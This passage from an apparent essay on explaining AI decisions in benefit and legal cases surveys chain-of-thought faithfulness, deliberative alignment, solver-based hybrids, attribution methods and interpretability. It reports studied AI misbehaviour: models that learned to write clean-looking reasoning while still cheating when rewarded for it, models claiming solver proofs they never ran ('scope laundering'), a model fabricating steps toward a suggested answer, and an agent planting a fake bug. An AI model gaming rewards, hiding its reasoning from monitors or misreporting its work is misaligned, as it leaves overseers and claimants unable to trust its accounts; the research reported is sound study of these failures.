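Barez and colleagues argue, from both experiments and the way these networks work, that chain of thought alone does not explain a model's output. A language model runs many computations at once, and several of them may lead to the same answer. Asked to divide 24 by 3, it may recall the result, recognise the 8 times table and calculate, all in parallel. Its text contains only one line of steps, so at best it covers part of what happened.

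They also show that researchers often rely on chain of thought anyway. They collected 1,000 recent papers about it and had GPT-4o classify their claims. In about 22 per cent, the method or a safety argument would fail if the text did not reflect the model's actual reasoning. The share was similar among papers on law and finance, but there were only 13 of them.

Other researchers reply that the text is sometimes part of the computation. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper needs the intermediate results, so the notes are part of the calculation. A model facing a problem too hard to solve in one pass must also write down intermediate results and use them. Consistent with this, Lanham and colleagues found that models relied more on their written reasoning for harder sums. Barez and colleagues accept much of this reply and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by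 task.

For public decisions, the reply is most convincing where the law is complicated, because a model working through a long statute with nested exceptions may well need its written steps. The hospital benefit has only six conditions, so a capable model could probably decide most claims without writing anything. The reasons it writes in routine cases would then be the least likely to have produced the outcome.

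Written reasoning can meet the requirement that its steps matter and still be incomplete, because it can omit something decisive. In the case of the man who lives 47 miles from the hospital in a straight line and 53 by road, a model might write down 53, compare it with 50 and grant the claim, and each of those steps might be necessary to its decision. But a detail in his file that the model never mentions could have led it to measure by road.

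Supporters of chain of thought often have a more modest aim called monitorability, which is how well a reader of the text can detect behaviour of interest, such as cheating on a task. The text need not reveal everything for this. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in 2025 that chains of thought did reveal models exploiting flaws in their training tasks. But when the researchers also rewarded the models during training for clean-looking chains of thought, the models learned to write harmless text while still cheating.

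Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently. Outsiders therefore have trouble following changes in monitorability.

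An authority could check a monitorable model's reasoning across thousands of files for warning signs, such as mentions of a claimant's nationality, and this would be a real safeguard. But a claimant who wants to contest her own refusal needs to know which considerations decided her case, and she can't learn that from the absence of warning signs.

### Training a model to reason from written policies

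Perhaps developers could train models to decide from the rules in the first place. OpenAI's method of deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closest to this. It teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to reason from them before answering. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Researchers give a model a user's request together with the relevant policy, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
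2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades these examples, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. They train the model on the selected examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. In a further round of training, a grader with access to the policy rewards good answers. It does not see the reasoning, because rewarding attractive reasoning might teach the model to write misleading text.

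An authority could in principle do the same with benefit rules. The model's reasoning would then cite the right conditions more often, and its decisions might follow them more closely. Both changes would be useful, and the second would help claimants even if the written reasons were not the ones the model decided on.

This method does not by itself ensure that the model decides on the basis of the rule it cites. The training examples teach the model to refer to the policy, and the later rewards depend on its answer. A model could do well on both by learning the right answers in some other way and adding citations like those in the examples. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes one incentive to write misleading reasoning, but it does not directly reward faithful reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues audited a legal-reasoning model with a different type of specialist training, and its verdicts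 depended on the named authority no more than those of the general models taken together. This is weak evidence because the researchers had only an approximate copy of that model.

The source of the example reasoning also matters. In *JPO* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict criminal judgments, using reasons written by a "teacher" model that had seen both the case and the actual judgment. In early experiments the teacher worked backwards from the outcome, so the researchers constrained it to reason forwards from the facts. Legal experts then changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The model trained on forward reasoning correctly changed its prediction markedly more often than the one trained on backward reasoning.

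This result shows more directly that the prediction responds to the legally relevant facts than that the written reasoning drives it. The researchers take it as evidence of the second claim, but a model whose predictions didn't depend on its written reasoning could also respond to the quantity of drugs. To test whether the reasoning affects the prediction, they would have to alter the reasoning while keeping the facts the same, as Lanham and colleagues did.

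Training the rules into a model also makes the authority-swap test harder to run. A tester can replace a rule in the prompt in seconds, but deliberative alignment puts the rules in the weights. Benefit rules change often, and if the capital limit rose from £3,000 to £3,500, the authority would have to retrain the model or override what it had learned, then check that it no longer refused claimants with £3,200 in savings.

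## Having a language model apply the law and a solver check it

A model could write faithful reasons and still apply the law badly. Skill at applying the law is easier to test than faithfulness, because a tester can compare each step of the written reasoning with a correct analysis without knowing what happened inside the model.

Counting correct outcomes is a poor test of how well a language model applies the law. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, tested a language model in three set-ups. A program that always answered "violation" would have been right 77 per cent of the time. The model matched that figure in two set-ups and got one more case right in the third. Yet three human annotators found that the quality of its reasoning differed markedly between set-ups.

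### Differences that matter and differences that don't

In the trade-secret dispute *Bribed*, the plaintiff relied on a precedent about deception, although the defendant had used bribery. Lawyers often have to judge whether a difference like this makes a precedent irrelevant. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) turned that judgment into three tasks whose answers a computer can calculate.

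Each case is described by its factors, as in the CATO program, and the factors are arranged in a hierarchy. A factor supports a more abstract concern, such as whether the defendant used questionable means, and concerns bear on legal issues, such as whether the parties had a confidential relationship. Each link is strong or weak. Weak support for a concern doesn't count if the other side has a factor in the same case with a strong link to that concern.

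The models had to do the following:

1. List the distinctions between a new case and a precedent. A distinction is a factor that helped the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or one that favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the new case.
2. Take one distinction and decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it, because the other case has nothing to support the same concern, and whether an opponent could downplay it, because the other case has a substitute.
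3. List every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and an opponent cannot downplay.

If bribery supports the same concern as deception, the plaintiff in *Bribed* can downplay the absence of deception. Zhang and colleagues also give an example of a significant distinction. In the precedent, a company lost because it had taken no security measures. In the new case, a company also took none, but the former employee it is suing knew the information was confidential. Nothing in the precedent supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, so the new plaintiff has a good argument that the precedent should not apply.

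Each task had 253 computer-generated pairs of cases, with four factors per case. All six models did the first task perfectly. The five reasoning models scored between 64.82 and 92.09 per cent on the second task, and between 11.46 and 33.99 per cent on the third. GPT-5 was best on the second task but scored only 23.32 per cent on the third.

The third task is strict, because one wrong entry spoils the whole list. But that doesn't fully explain GPT-5's result. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged each of them as accurately as it did in the second task, and its errors were independent, it would have got all eight right about 52 per cent of the time:

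$$0.9209^8 \approx 0.52$$

The third task's cases may have been harder, or the model may have lost track when examining several distinctions in a row. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B called a difference significant because it had overlooked another factor in the precedent that supported the same issue by a different route. The definitions may also have caused confusion, because the prompt tells the model to look for a substitute in the other case, while the paper's worked example involves looking in the case that already has the distinction.

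On the second task, GPT-5 wrote about 45 per cent more when it was wrong than when it was right, so longer reasoning was not a sign of better reasoning.

These models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for later models on the three tasks. Newer models may do much better, so the scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) also uses CATO's factors, but looks for them in models' internal activations.

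### Dividing the work

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correct answers with a deterministic program that applied their definitions. If a program can do this part of the reasoning, a language model only needs to give it the right inputs. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, called neuro-symbolic or hybrid systems, are now common in research. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep learning, and classed about 45 per cent as hybrids.

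For the hospital benefit, a hybrid system could work like this:

1. A person or a language model translates the six conditions into formal rules.
2. A language model reads the claimant's letter and documents and writes the facts in the same formal language, for example that the patient is an out-patient and the distance is 20 miles.
3. The model turns the question "Is she entitled?" into a formal query.
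4. A solver, a program that checks mechanically whether a conclusion follows from formal premises, works out the answer.
5. The solver's proof becomes the explanation, and a language model may rewrite it as a letter.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* that an auditor can be sure such a system reached its answer by the path set out in the logic program. A chain of thought gives no such assurance. For the inference in the fourth step, a hybrid therefore provides the operative reasons required by the argument against neural decision-makers.

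The final letter can weaken this assurance. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* describes a system in which users do not see the solver's result directly. A language model acting as judge combines that result with principles of interpretation and similar past cases, then writes the decision, which may not match the proof.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla would instead use the method to check whether the explanations that public agencies send out are legally adequate. A solver could show that a refusal letter gives a sound reason under the encoded rules, but not that the agency refused the claim for that reason.

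### A valid proof of the wrong answer

The distance condition shows how a translation can go wrong. In English, the claimant must live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient. A model that translated this phrase by phrase, using an arrow for "if" and $\vee$ for "or", would write:

$$(\text{in-patient} \rightarrow d < 50) \vee (\text{out-patient} \rightarrow d \geq 50)$$

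This looks faithful to the English. In standard logic, though, a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. For the woman of 62, whose husband is an out-patient 20 miles away, the solver would reason as follows:

1. The patient is not an in-patient.
2. So the statement "if the patient is an in-patient, the distance is under 50 miles" is true.
3. So at least one of the two alternatives is true, and she meets the distance condition.
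4. She meets the other five conditions, so she is entitled to the benefit.

Every step follows from the ones before it, but the conclusion is wrong. The mistake affects more than her case, because this formula is true for every patient at every distance. The authority would have accidentally abolished the distance rule, and its decisions would resemble those of Bench-Capon's networks, which also ignored distance. Here, though, the whole mistake is in one line that a trained reader can find and correct.

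The solver can help find it. If someone asks for a claimant who fails the distance condition, the solver will report that none is possible, which should raise suspicion. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes checks of this type for tax rules, such as asking a solver whether any inputs would produce a negative tax bill. Another method is to have a solver search for cases on which two translations disagree. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites work by Vernie and Grabmair that does this for language models' translations of EU law. Neither check will catch a mistake that looks reasonable and appears in both translations.

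The model can also misread the facts. Suppose the rules are correct, and a man writes that his wife is in a hospital 20 miles away and "has her treatment on Tuesdays". She is an in-patient, so he qualifies, but the model takes the weekly treatment to mean that she is an out-patient. The solver then correctly concludes that an out-patient's spouse who lives 20 miles away must be refused. Lawyers can check the translation of the rules once, before the system decides any claims, but the model has to translate a new set of facts for every claimant.

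### How often the translation works

Some of the best evidence comes from tax law. SARA, a widely used test, contains nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 invented cases. Its creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated everything into Prolog by hand. Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 cases in which the system must calculate a person's tax, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run or took longer than ten seconds, they counted the system as declining to answer.

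| Method | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Model answers directly | o3 | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Model translates statute and facts | GPT-5 | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Model translates statute and facts | o3 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Model translates facts, people translated statute | GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Model translates facts, people translated statute | o3 | 81 | 13 | 6 |

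When GPT-5 translated both the law and the facts, 66 of its programs produced an answer, and 13 of those answers were wrong. About a fifth of the proofs that a taxpayer could have inspected therefore led to the wrong bill, so a working program is weak evidence of a correct translation. According to a figure quoted in *Closing the Loop*, 88.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law into Catala were syntactically valid, but a valid program can still misstate the law.

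GPT-5 did best when people had translated the statute. It was also given five similar cases with their translations as examples, so the hand-written rules were not its only advantage. Stricter checking removed more errors but left more cases unanswered. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if its direct calculation agreed with the result of this method, 47 answers were right, none was wrong, and 53 cases had no answer. An authority that worked this way would have to send about half its claims to an official.

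Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (*Reasoners or Translators?*, 2026) tested newer models and suspected that some had seen SARA during training. Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original wording of a SARA case from close paraphrases, so they changed numbers in the statutes and cases. On yes-or-no questions that required calculation, GPT-5's accuracy then fell from 98 to 73 per cent when it answered directly, but stayed at 95 per cent when it translated the facts for Prolog, which applied hand-coded rules.

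Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The false statements in the altered test were wrong by only 1 to 5 per cent of the tax due, which makes them hard to spot. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, the same changes reduced its direct score only from 80 to 74 per cent. The hybrid still did better on this task, scoring 89 per cent on the altered cases.

The order was reversed on questions about concepts instead of sums, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. GPT-5 scored 90 per cent on these when it answered directly and 81 per cent through Prolog. A solver is most useful for long calculations with many conditions, and less useful when the hard part is deciding whether the facts fit a legal category, as it is in many disputed claims.

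Commercial contracts with many branches also suit a solver. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, describe a system that uses a language model once to translate a contract into a graph of rules, then runs the graph for each transaction. On a transport contract with 76 decision states, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 22 and 46 per cent when they reread the contract for each transaction, while the graph scored 98 per cent. In all four contracts tested, the models' arithmetic was almost always right, but they often used the wrong inputs, such as the rate for a different weight class. Both of the graph system's errors came from the small language model that selects clauses and passes facts to the graph. Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that makes the system, although lawyers and other experts supplied the interpretation behind the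 correct answers.

### Who decides what counts as a correct translation

The correct answers in SARA come from running the hand-coded rules. A hybrid that uses those same rules therefore cannot lose marks for misreading the statute, even if the people who coded the rules misread it. Bae argues that this kind of grading can make legal programs look better than they are.

He tested his program for deciding which Korean companies legally count as small or medium-sized against 10,901 yearly disclosures in which listed companies stated their status. The program agreed with the disclosures in 83 to 86 per cent of cases. Adding one transitional provision, from the addenda to an amendment, outside the main text, raised this to between 89 and 90 per cent. The provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until the end of March 2018.

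The provision also had two possible readings. Under the first, a company that was still too large in April 2018 got a further three-year grace period, and under the second it lost its status at once. Bae preferred the second, and the disclosures matched it in 130 of the 189 cases where the readings gave different results. He acknowledges that this favours his reading but doesn't settle the question. The disclosures record what companies did, and a common practice can be unlawful, as Robodebt was.

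People who translate statutes by hand face the same difficulty. Bae cites a study in which legally trained coders produced different versions of the Australian Copyright Act unless they had first agreed on its key terms.

### What strict logic leaves out

Even when the reading is not in dispute, legal texts omit premises that everyone takes for granted. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this in ContractNLI, the collection of confidentiality agreements that Sadhu and colleagues also used. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The original labels reflected an ordinary legal reading. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by a stricter test. With $P$ for the clause and $H$ for the statement:

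- $P$ entails $H$ if $P \wedge \neg H$ is impossible;
- $P$ contradicts $H$ if $P \wedge H$ is impossible;
- otherwise the label is "neutral".

Under this test, 89 examples moved from "entailment" or "contradiction" to "neutral", and only 18 moved the other way. For example, one clause covered all information disclosed, whatever the form of disclosure. A lawyer would conclude that it covers information passed on in conversation, but the strict label is "neutral" because the clause does not state that speaking is a form of disclosure. Even people trained in the strict test found it hard to apply, and two annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the labels.

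The researchers then had five models classify the examples in different ways. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated the clause and the statement into logic and gave its own verdict on the result. In the third, Z3, a widely used solver, gave the verdict on the model's translation. The percentages of correct answers by the strict labels were:

| Model | Direct answer | Model's verdict on the logic | Z3's verdict on the logic |
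|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Z3's results look poor for three of the models, since always giving the most common label would have scored 48 per cent. Much of this is due to bad code. After three rounds of repairs, 28.7 per cent of Llama's programs and 23.6 per cent of DeepSeek's were still unusable, while all of Claude's worked.

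Using Z3 led to fewer unsupported conclusions. When Claude answered directly, it wrongly treated neutral statements as entailed in 20.3 per cent of all examples, compared with 3.9 per cent when Z3 was used. This difference could help or harm a benefit claimant, depending on how the authority treats an unproved claim. If the system uses negation as failure, which treats whatever can't be proved as false, it will refuse a claimant whose proof lacks only a premise that nobody thought to write down.

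A model prompted to supply such premises may invent some, and a solver processes invented premises the same way as real ones. Given a clause about returning materials on request, one model added rules that weren't in the clause, about permissions and about obligations that continue after the agreement ends.

### Verdicts that never went through the solver

In the second method, the models were told to reach their verdicts by running the solver, but they often gave a verdict without running it. When Wang and colleagues ran the code themselves, they found many cases in which the model had reported "entailment" or "contradiction" but the solver returned "neutral". They call this scope laundering, because an informal judgment is made to look like a formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. Leaving out unusable programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6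 per cent.

Someone who looks only at accuracy could miss this, because the table shows that all five models' own verdicts on the logic were right more often than Z3's. Some of these unproved verdicts were therefore correct, probably because the model had filled a gap that its translation left open. A claimant who received one of these correct verdicts would also receive a formal-looking justification that had not produced it.

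This failure is easier to prevent than most unfaithful reasoning. An authority can run the solver itself, keep the record, and ignore the model's report of the result. It would then have to accept the solver's lower accuracy or improve the translations.

### Where the network still decides

Suppose an authority does this, and its lawyers have checked the six rules. If the system refuses the woman of 62, the solver guarantees that the refusal follows from the encoded distance rule and the two recorded facts, and that the system reached it that way. It doesn't guarantee that the facts are right, that the rule means what the lawyers took it to mean, or that the letter matches the proof. The authority could make the letter match by using fixed wording for each failed condition.

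Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could also expose the missing premises. When a conclusion doesn't follow, the solver can search for the smallest set of added assumptions that would make it follow, and a lawyer can decide whether to accept them. They have not yet tested this with lawyers. For the man who lives 47 miles from the hospital in a straight line and 53 by road, the solver could show that refusal requires assuming that distance means straight-line distance. An official would then have to choose openly how to measure distance and defend that choice. This works only if the translation records both distances.

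The network still has to classify the facts of each claim. In simple cases, claimants can catch its mistakes. If a letter includes "We have recorded your wife as an out-patient", a man whose wife is an in-patient can spot the error and correct it without knowing how the model works. With a term like "good character", the classification is most of the decision. If a model reads an applicant's file and records that he is not of good character, the solver can prove that he does not qualify for naturalisation, but the proof will contain no reason for the finding about his character. He could ask the model for its reasons, but the earlier doubts about faithfulness would apply to its answer. The other possibility is to look for the reasons in the network's computation.

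## Recovering reasons from inside the network

Researchers can look for a network's reasons without relying on its own explanations. They can vary the inputs and observe how the output changes, which requires only permission to run the model. They can also trace the computation from layer to layer, but this requires access to the weights and far more work.

### Scoring the facts of a claim

LIME and SHAP, the tools that Steging and colleagues applied to their networks, are both methods of feature attribution, which scores the inputs behind one output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works on any classifier. To explain one claim, it does the following:

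1. Make many altered copies of the claim, each with some of the facts changed.
2. Run every copy through the network and record the outputs.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few facts to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily.
4. Report the weight of each fact.

Suppose a network has learned the distance rule perfectly and refuses the woman of 62, whose husband is an out-patient 20 miles away. Suppose also that LIME varies only two facts, "out-patient" and "under 50 miles". Changing either one turns the refusal into a grant, but changing both produces a refusal again, because an in-patient's spouse must live within 50 miles. No weighted sum can reproduce that reversal. If LIME counted all four combinations equally, both weights would be zero, wrongly suggesting that neither fact mattered. If it counts the copies most like her case more heavily, both facts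 correctly appear as reasons against her. The explanation therefore depends on how LIME weights the copies, a setting that has nothing to do with the network. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns more generally that users should not overlook the procedure's sources of uncertainty.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, has a firmer mathematical basis. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ facts, and let $v(S)$ be the network's average output when the facts in $S$ have the claimant's values and the others vary across a comparison group. The score of fact $i$ is:

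$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket measures how much the output changes when we add fact $i$ to the facts already fixed. The fraction averages this change over every order in which we could add the facts.

For the woman of 62, take a comparison group who all meet the other five conditions. Half have a spouse who is an in-patient, and half of each group live less than 50 miles away. The network grants half of these claims. Fixing "out-patient" alone leaves the average at one half, and so does fixing "under 50 miles" alone, but fixing both reduces it to zero. Each fact therefore scores:

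$$\phi=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(0-\tfrac12\right)=-\tfrac14$$

The average of 0.5 plus the two scores equals her output of 0, a property called local accuracy. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists two more attractive properties of the method: a missing fact gets no score, and a fact's score never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that fact's contribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value has all three. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that calculating it exactly is impractical for large problems, and that the general-purpose approximation assumes the facts are independent. Age and savings are probably not independent in a real benefit file.

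Even exact SHAP scores don't identify the rule a network follows. Another network could give half a point for an in-patient and half a point for living at least 50 miles away. It would give the woman 0, and SHAP would again score her two facts at −0.25 each. But it would give a full point to an in-patient's spouse who lives 70 miles away, whom the scheme excludes. For both networks, SHAP correctly identifies the two facts that counted against her but not how they combined, which is what the distance rule specifies.

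### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have produced a different result. Walid Saba, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes an example from Wachter and colleagues in which a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have lent to someone earning £45,000. A computer can find these explanations by searching for small changes to the inputs that reverse the output.

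A network that had learned the rule would support two counterfactuals for the 62-year-old woman. She would have received the benefit if her husband had been an in-patient, or if she had lived at least 50 miles away. She can compare both with the published conditions, which she couldn't easily do with a score of −0.25.

Counterfactuals can also reveal that a network has learned the wrong rule. One of Bench-Capon's retrained networks put the pensionable age for women at 45, although the law sets it at 60. If that network refused a woman of 43 who met the other five conditions, a truthful letter would say that she would have received the benefit at 45. The refusal would be correct, but her lawyer could see from the letter that the network had used the wrong age, without inspecting its weights.

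The women aged 45 to 59 whom the same network mistakenly pays have no reason to ask for an explanation, so an auditor looking for the error would want counterfactuals for grants as well as refusals.

A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to report. In a 2020 paper that Saba discusses, Browne and Swift argue that counterfactuals are only slightly more meaningful than adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that make a network confidently misclassify it. Suppose a network would not have refused the woman if she had lived at least 50 miles away, or if her postcode had been different. An authority could truthfully report the distance and leave out the postcode.

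### Tracing a circuit

Neither method shows what happens between the input and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to find out for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The main obstacle is that a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so labelling neurons one by one doesn't work. Their method, circuit tracing, deals with this in several stages:

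1. Train a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas.
2. Run a prompt and record which features are active. Add "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the next word, and draw the result as a graph.
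4. Remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last stage is essential, because the graph describes the substitute and is only a hypothesis about the model itself.

In their introductory example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital. The graph contained the two-step route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

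The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the indirect one. Similarly, a model refusing a claim might apply the distance rule and also directly associate claims like this one with refusal. A letter that described only the distance rule would then give a real cause of the decision but omit the other.

In another example, the model gave a valid justification for its answer but misdescribed how it had reached it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate that the total was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

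The case closest to legal classification comes from medicine. The researchers told the model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for these facts activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and those features supported the suggestion. Pregnancy had the most influence, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a bile system disorder that it had also represented.

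An official who decides that someone is not of good character takes much the same steps, from facts to an unstated category and then to a consequence. But this example was a textbook case. In another medical example, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the possible diagnoses or just producing a question about a well-known danger sign.

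Circuit tracing can also detect a false justification. The researchers gave the model a calculation it could not do internally and a user's suggested answer. The model wrote out steps that led to that answer, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the answer to find an intermediate number that fit. The graph couldn't show why the model had attended to the suggestion, because the method treats attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words, as fixed. In a legal file, that would often be the disputed point, since the claimant may want to know why one document counted and another did not.

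The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained person typically needed one to two hours to understand a graph, and more time to verify it. Each graph explains one word of output, so a long decision would need many graphs. An authority could perhaps do this for a test case, but not for every refusal.

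### Words the model is ready to say

A faster method appeared in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for ideas that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, or vector, for each position in the text. The researchers measured how a small change to that vector affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

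$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The Jacobian lens applies $J_\ell$ to a vector, then converts the result to word scores in the same way the model converts its final vectors. This gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to output.

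One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

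The researchers also tested whether the model could use the same component for different purposes. Replacing the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. A legal finding similarly has to work with every rule that refers to it. Across all the categories they tried, though, such replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

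The words that the lens can detect account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, and much of what the model does doesn't use them. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently used information about the language in both tasks, but only naming the author depended on the component that the lens had found.

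This limits what an authority could conclude when the lens shows no improper reason. If a model marked down claimants under 65 by the kind of automatic process that kept it writing in Spanish, the lens might show nothing about age. Removing the strongest lens components severely damaged multi-step reasoning but barely affected simple classification, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and deciding a routine benefit claim may be closer to classification. The basic lens also finds only ideas that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss a concept such as "good character".

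In one experiment, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during unfinished tasks with a question inviting reflection, and trained it to answer by applying principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of values for its models. They then tested it without any interruption. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an earlier turn showed an agent failing to find a software bug and planting one. Training reduced the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real. When the researchers removed 176 word components related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

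In that test, ideas connected with the stated principles were mostly responsible for making the model honest, even though it never mentioned them. In a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, removing such components reversed only part of the improvement. These results are evidence against the claim that principles can appear only in a model's prose and never in its decisions. But a set of components for words like "honest" and "ethical" is much simpler than a legal rule, which has conditions and exceptions. Anthropic was also studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

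### Searching for legal neurons

Research on the internals of models doing legal tasks is at an earlier stage. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, examined seven open-weight models on multiple-choice law questions from China, the United States and Switzerland, and on other subjects such as medicine and mathematics. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by the effect of a small change in that activity on the probability of the right answer. They then switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores.

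Switching off the influential neurons usually reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons did far less harm. The three sets of legal questions shared relatively many influential neurons, which the researchers take as a sign of legal components that work across jurisdictions. In the two Qwen3 models, however, switching off the neurons for one task also ruined accuracy on nearly all the others.

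The near-zero scores suggest that part of the effect came from models no longer giving usable answers. The American questions have five options, so a model that had lost only its legal knowledge could still guess about 20 per cent of them correctly, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 53.4 per cent to zero. Some of the comparison figures are also odd. In GPT-OSS-20B, switching off random neurons raised the score on these questions from 20 to 46.6 per cent. Even a clean result would show only which neurons a model needs to answer legal questions, not that those neurons apply any rule.

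### Saba's argument that the steps can't be retraced

If Saba is right, none of this research can succeed. He argues that explaining a decision means running the inference in reverse, from the conclusion back to whatever produced it, and that a neural network makes this impossible. His argument has three premises:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics, meaning that the parts of the explanation must stand for something.
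2. There can be no semantics without invertible composition, meaning that one can always recover the parts from the whole.
3. Composition in deep neural networks is irreversible.

He credits the first premise to Browne and Swift and the other two to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that neural networks lack the structured representations that thought requires. He illustrates the third with a neuron that has two inputs and an output of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give that output, so nobody can tell from the output alone which combination produced it. He writes that a symbolic system, by contrast, keeps a map of how it assembled the parts.

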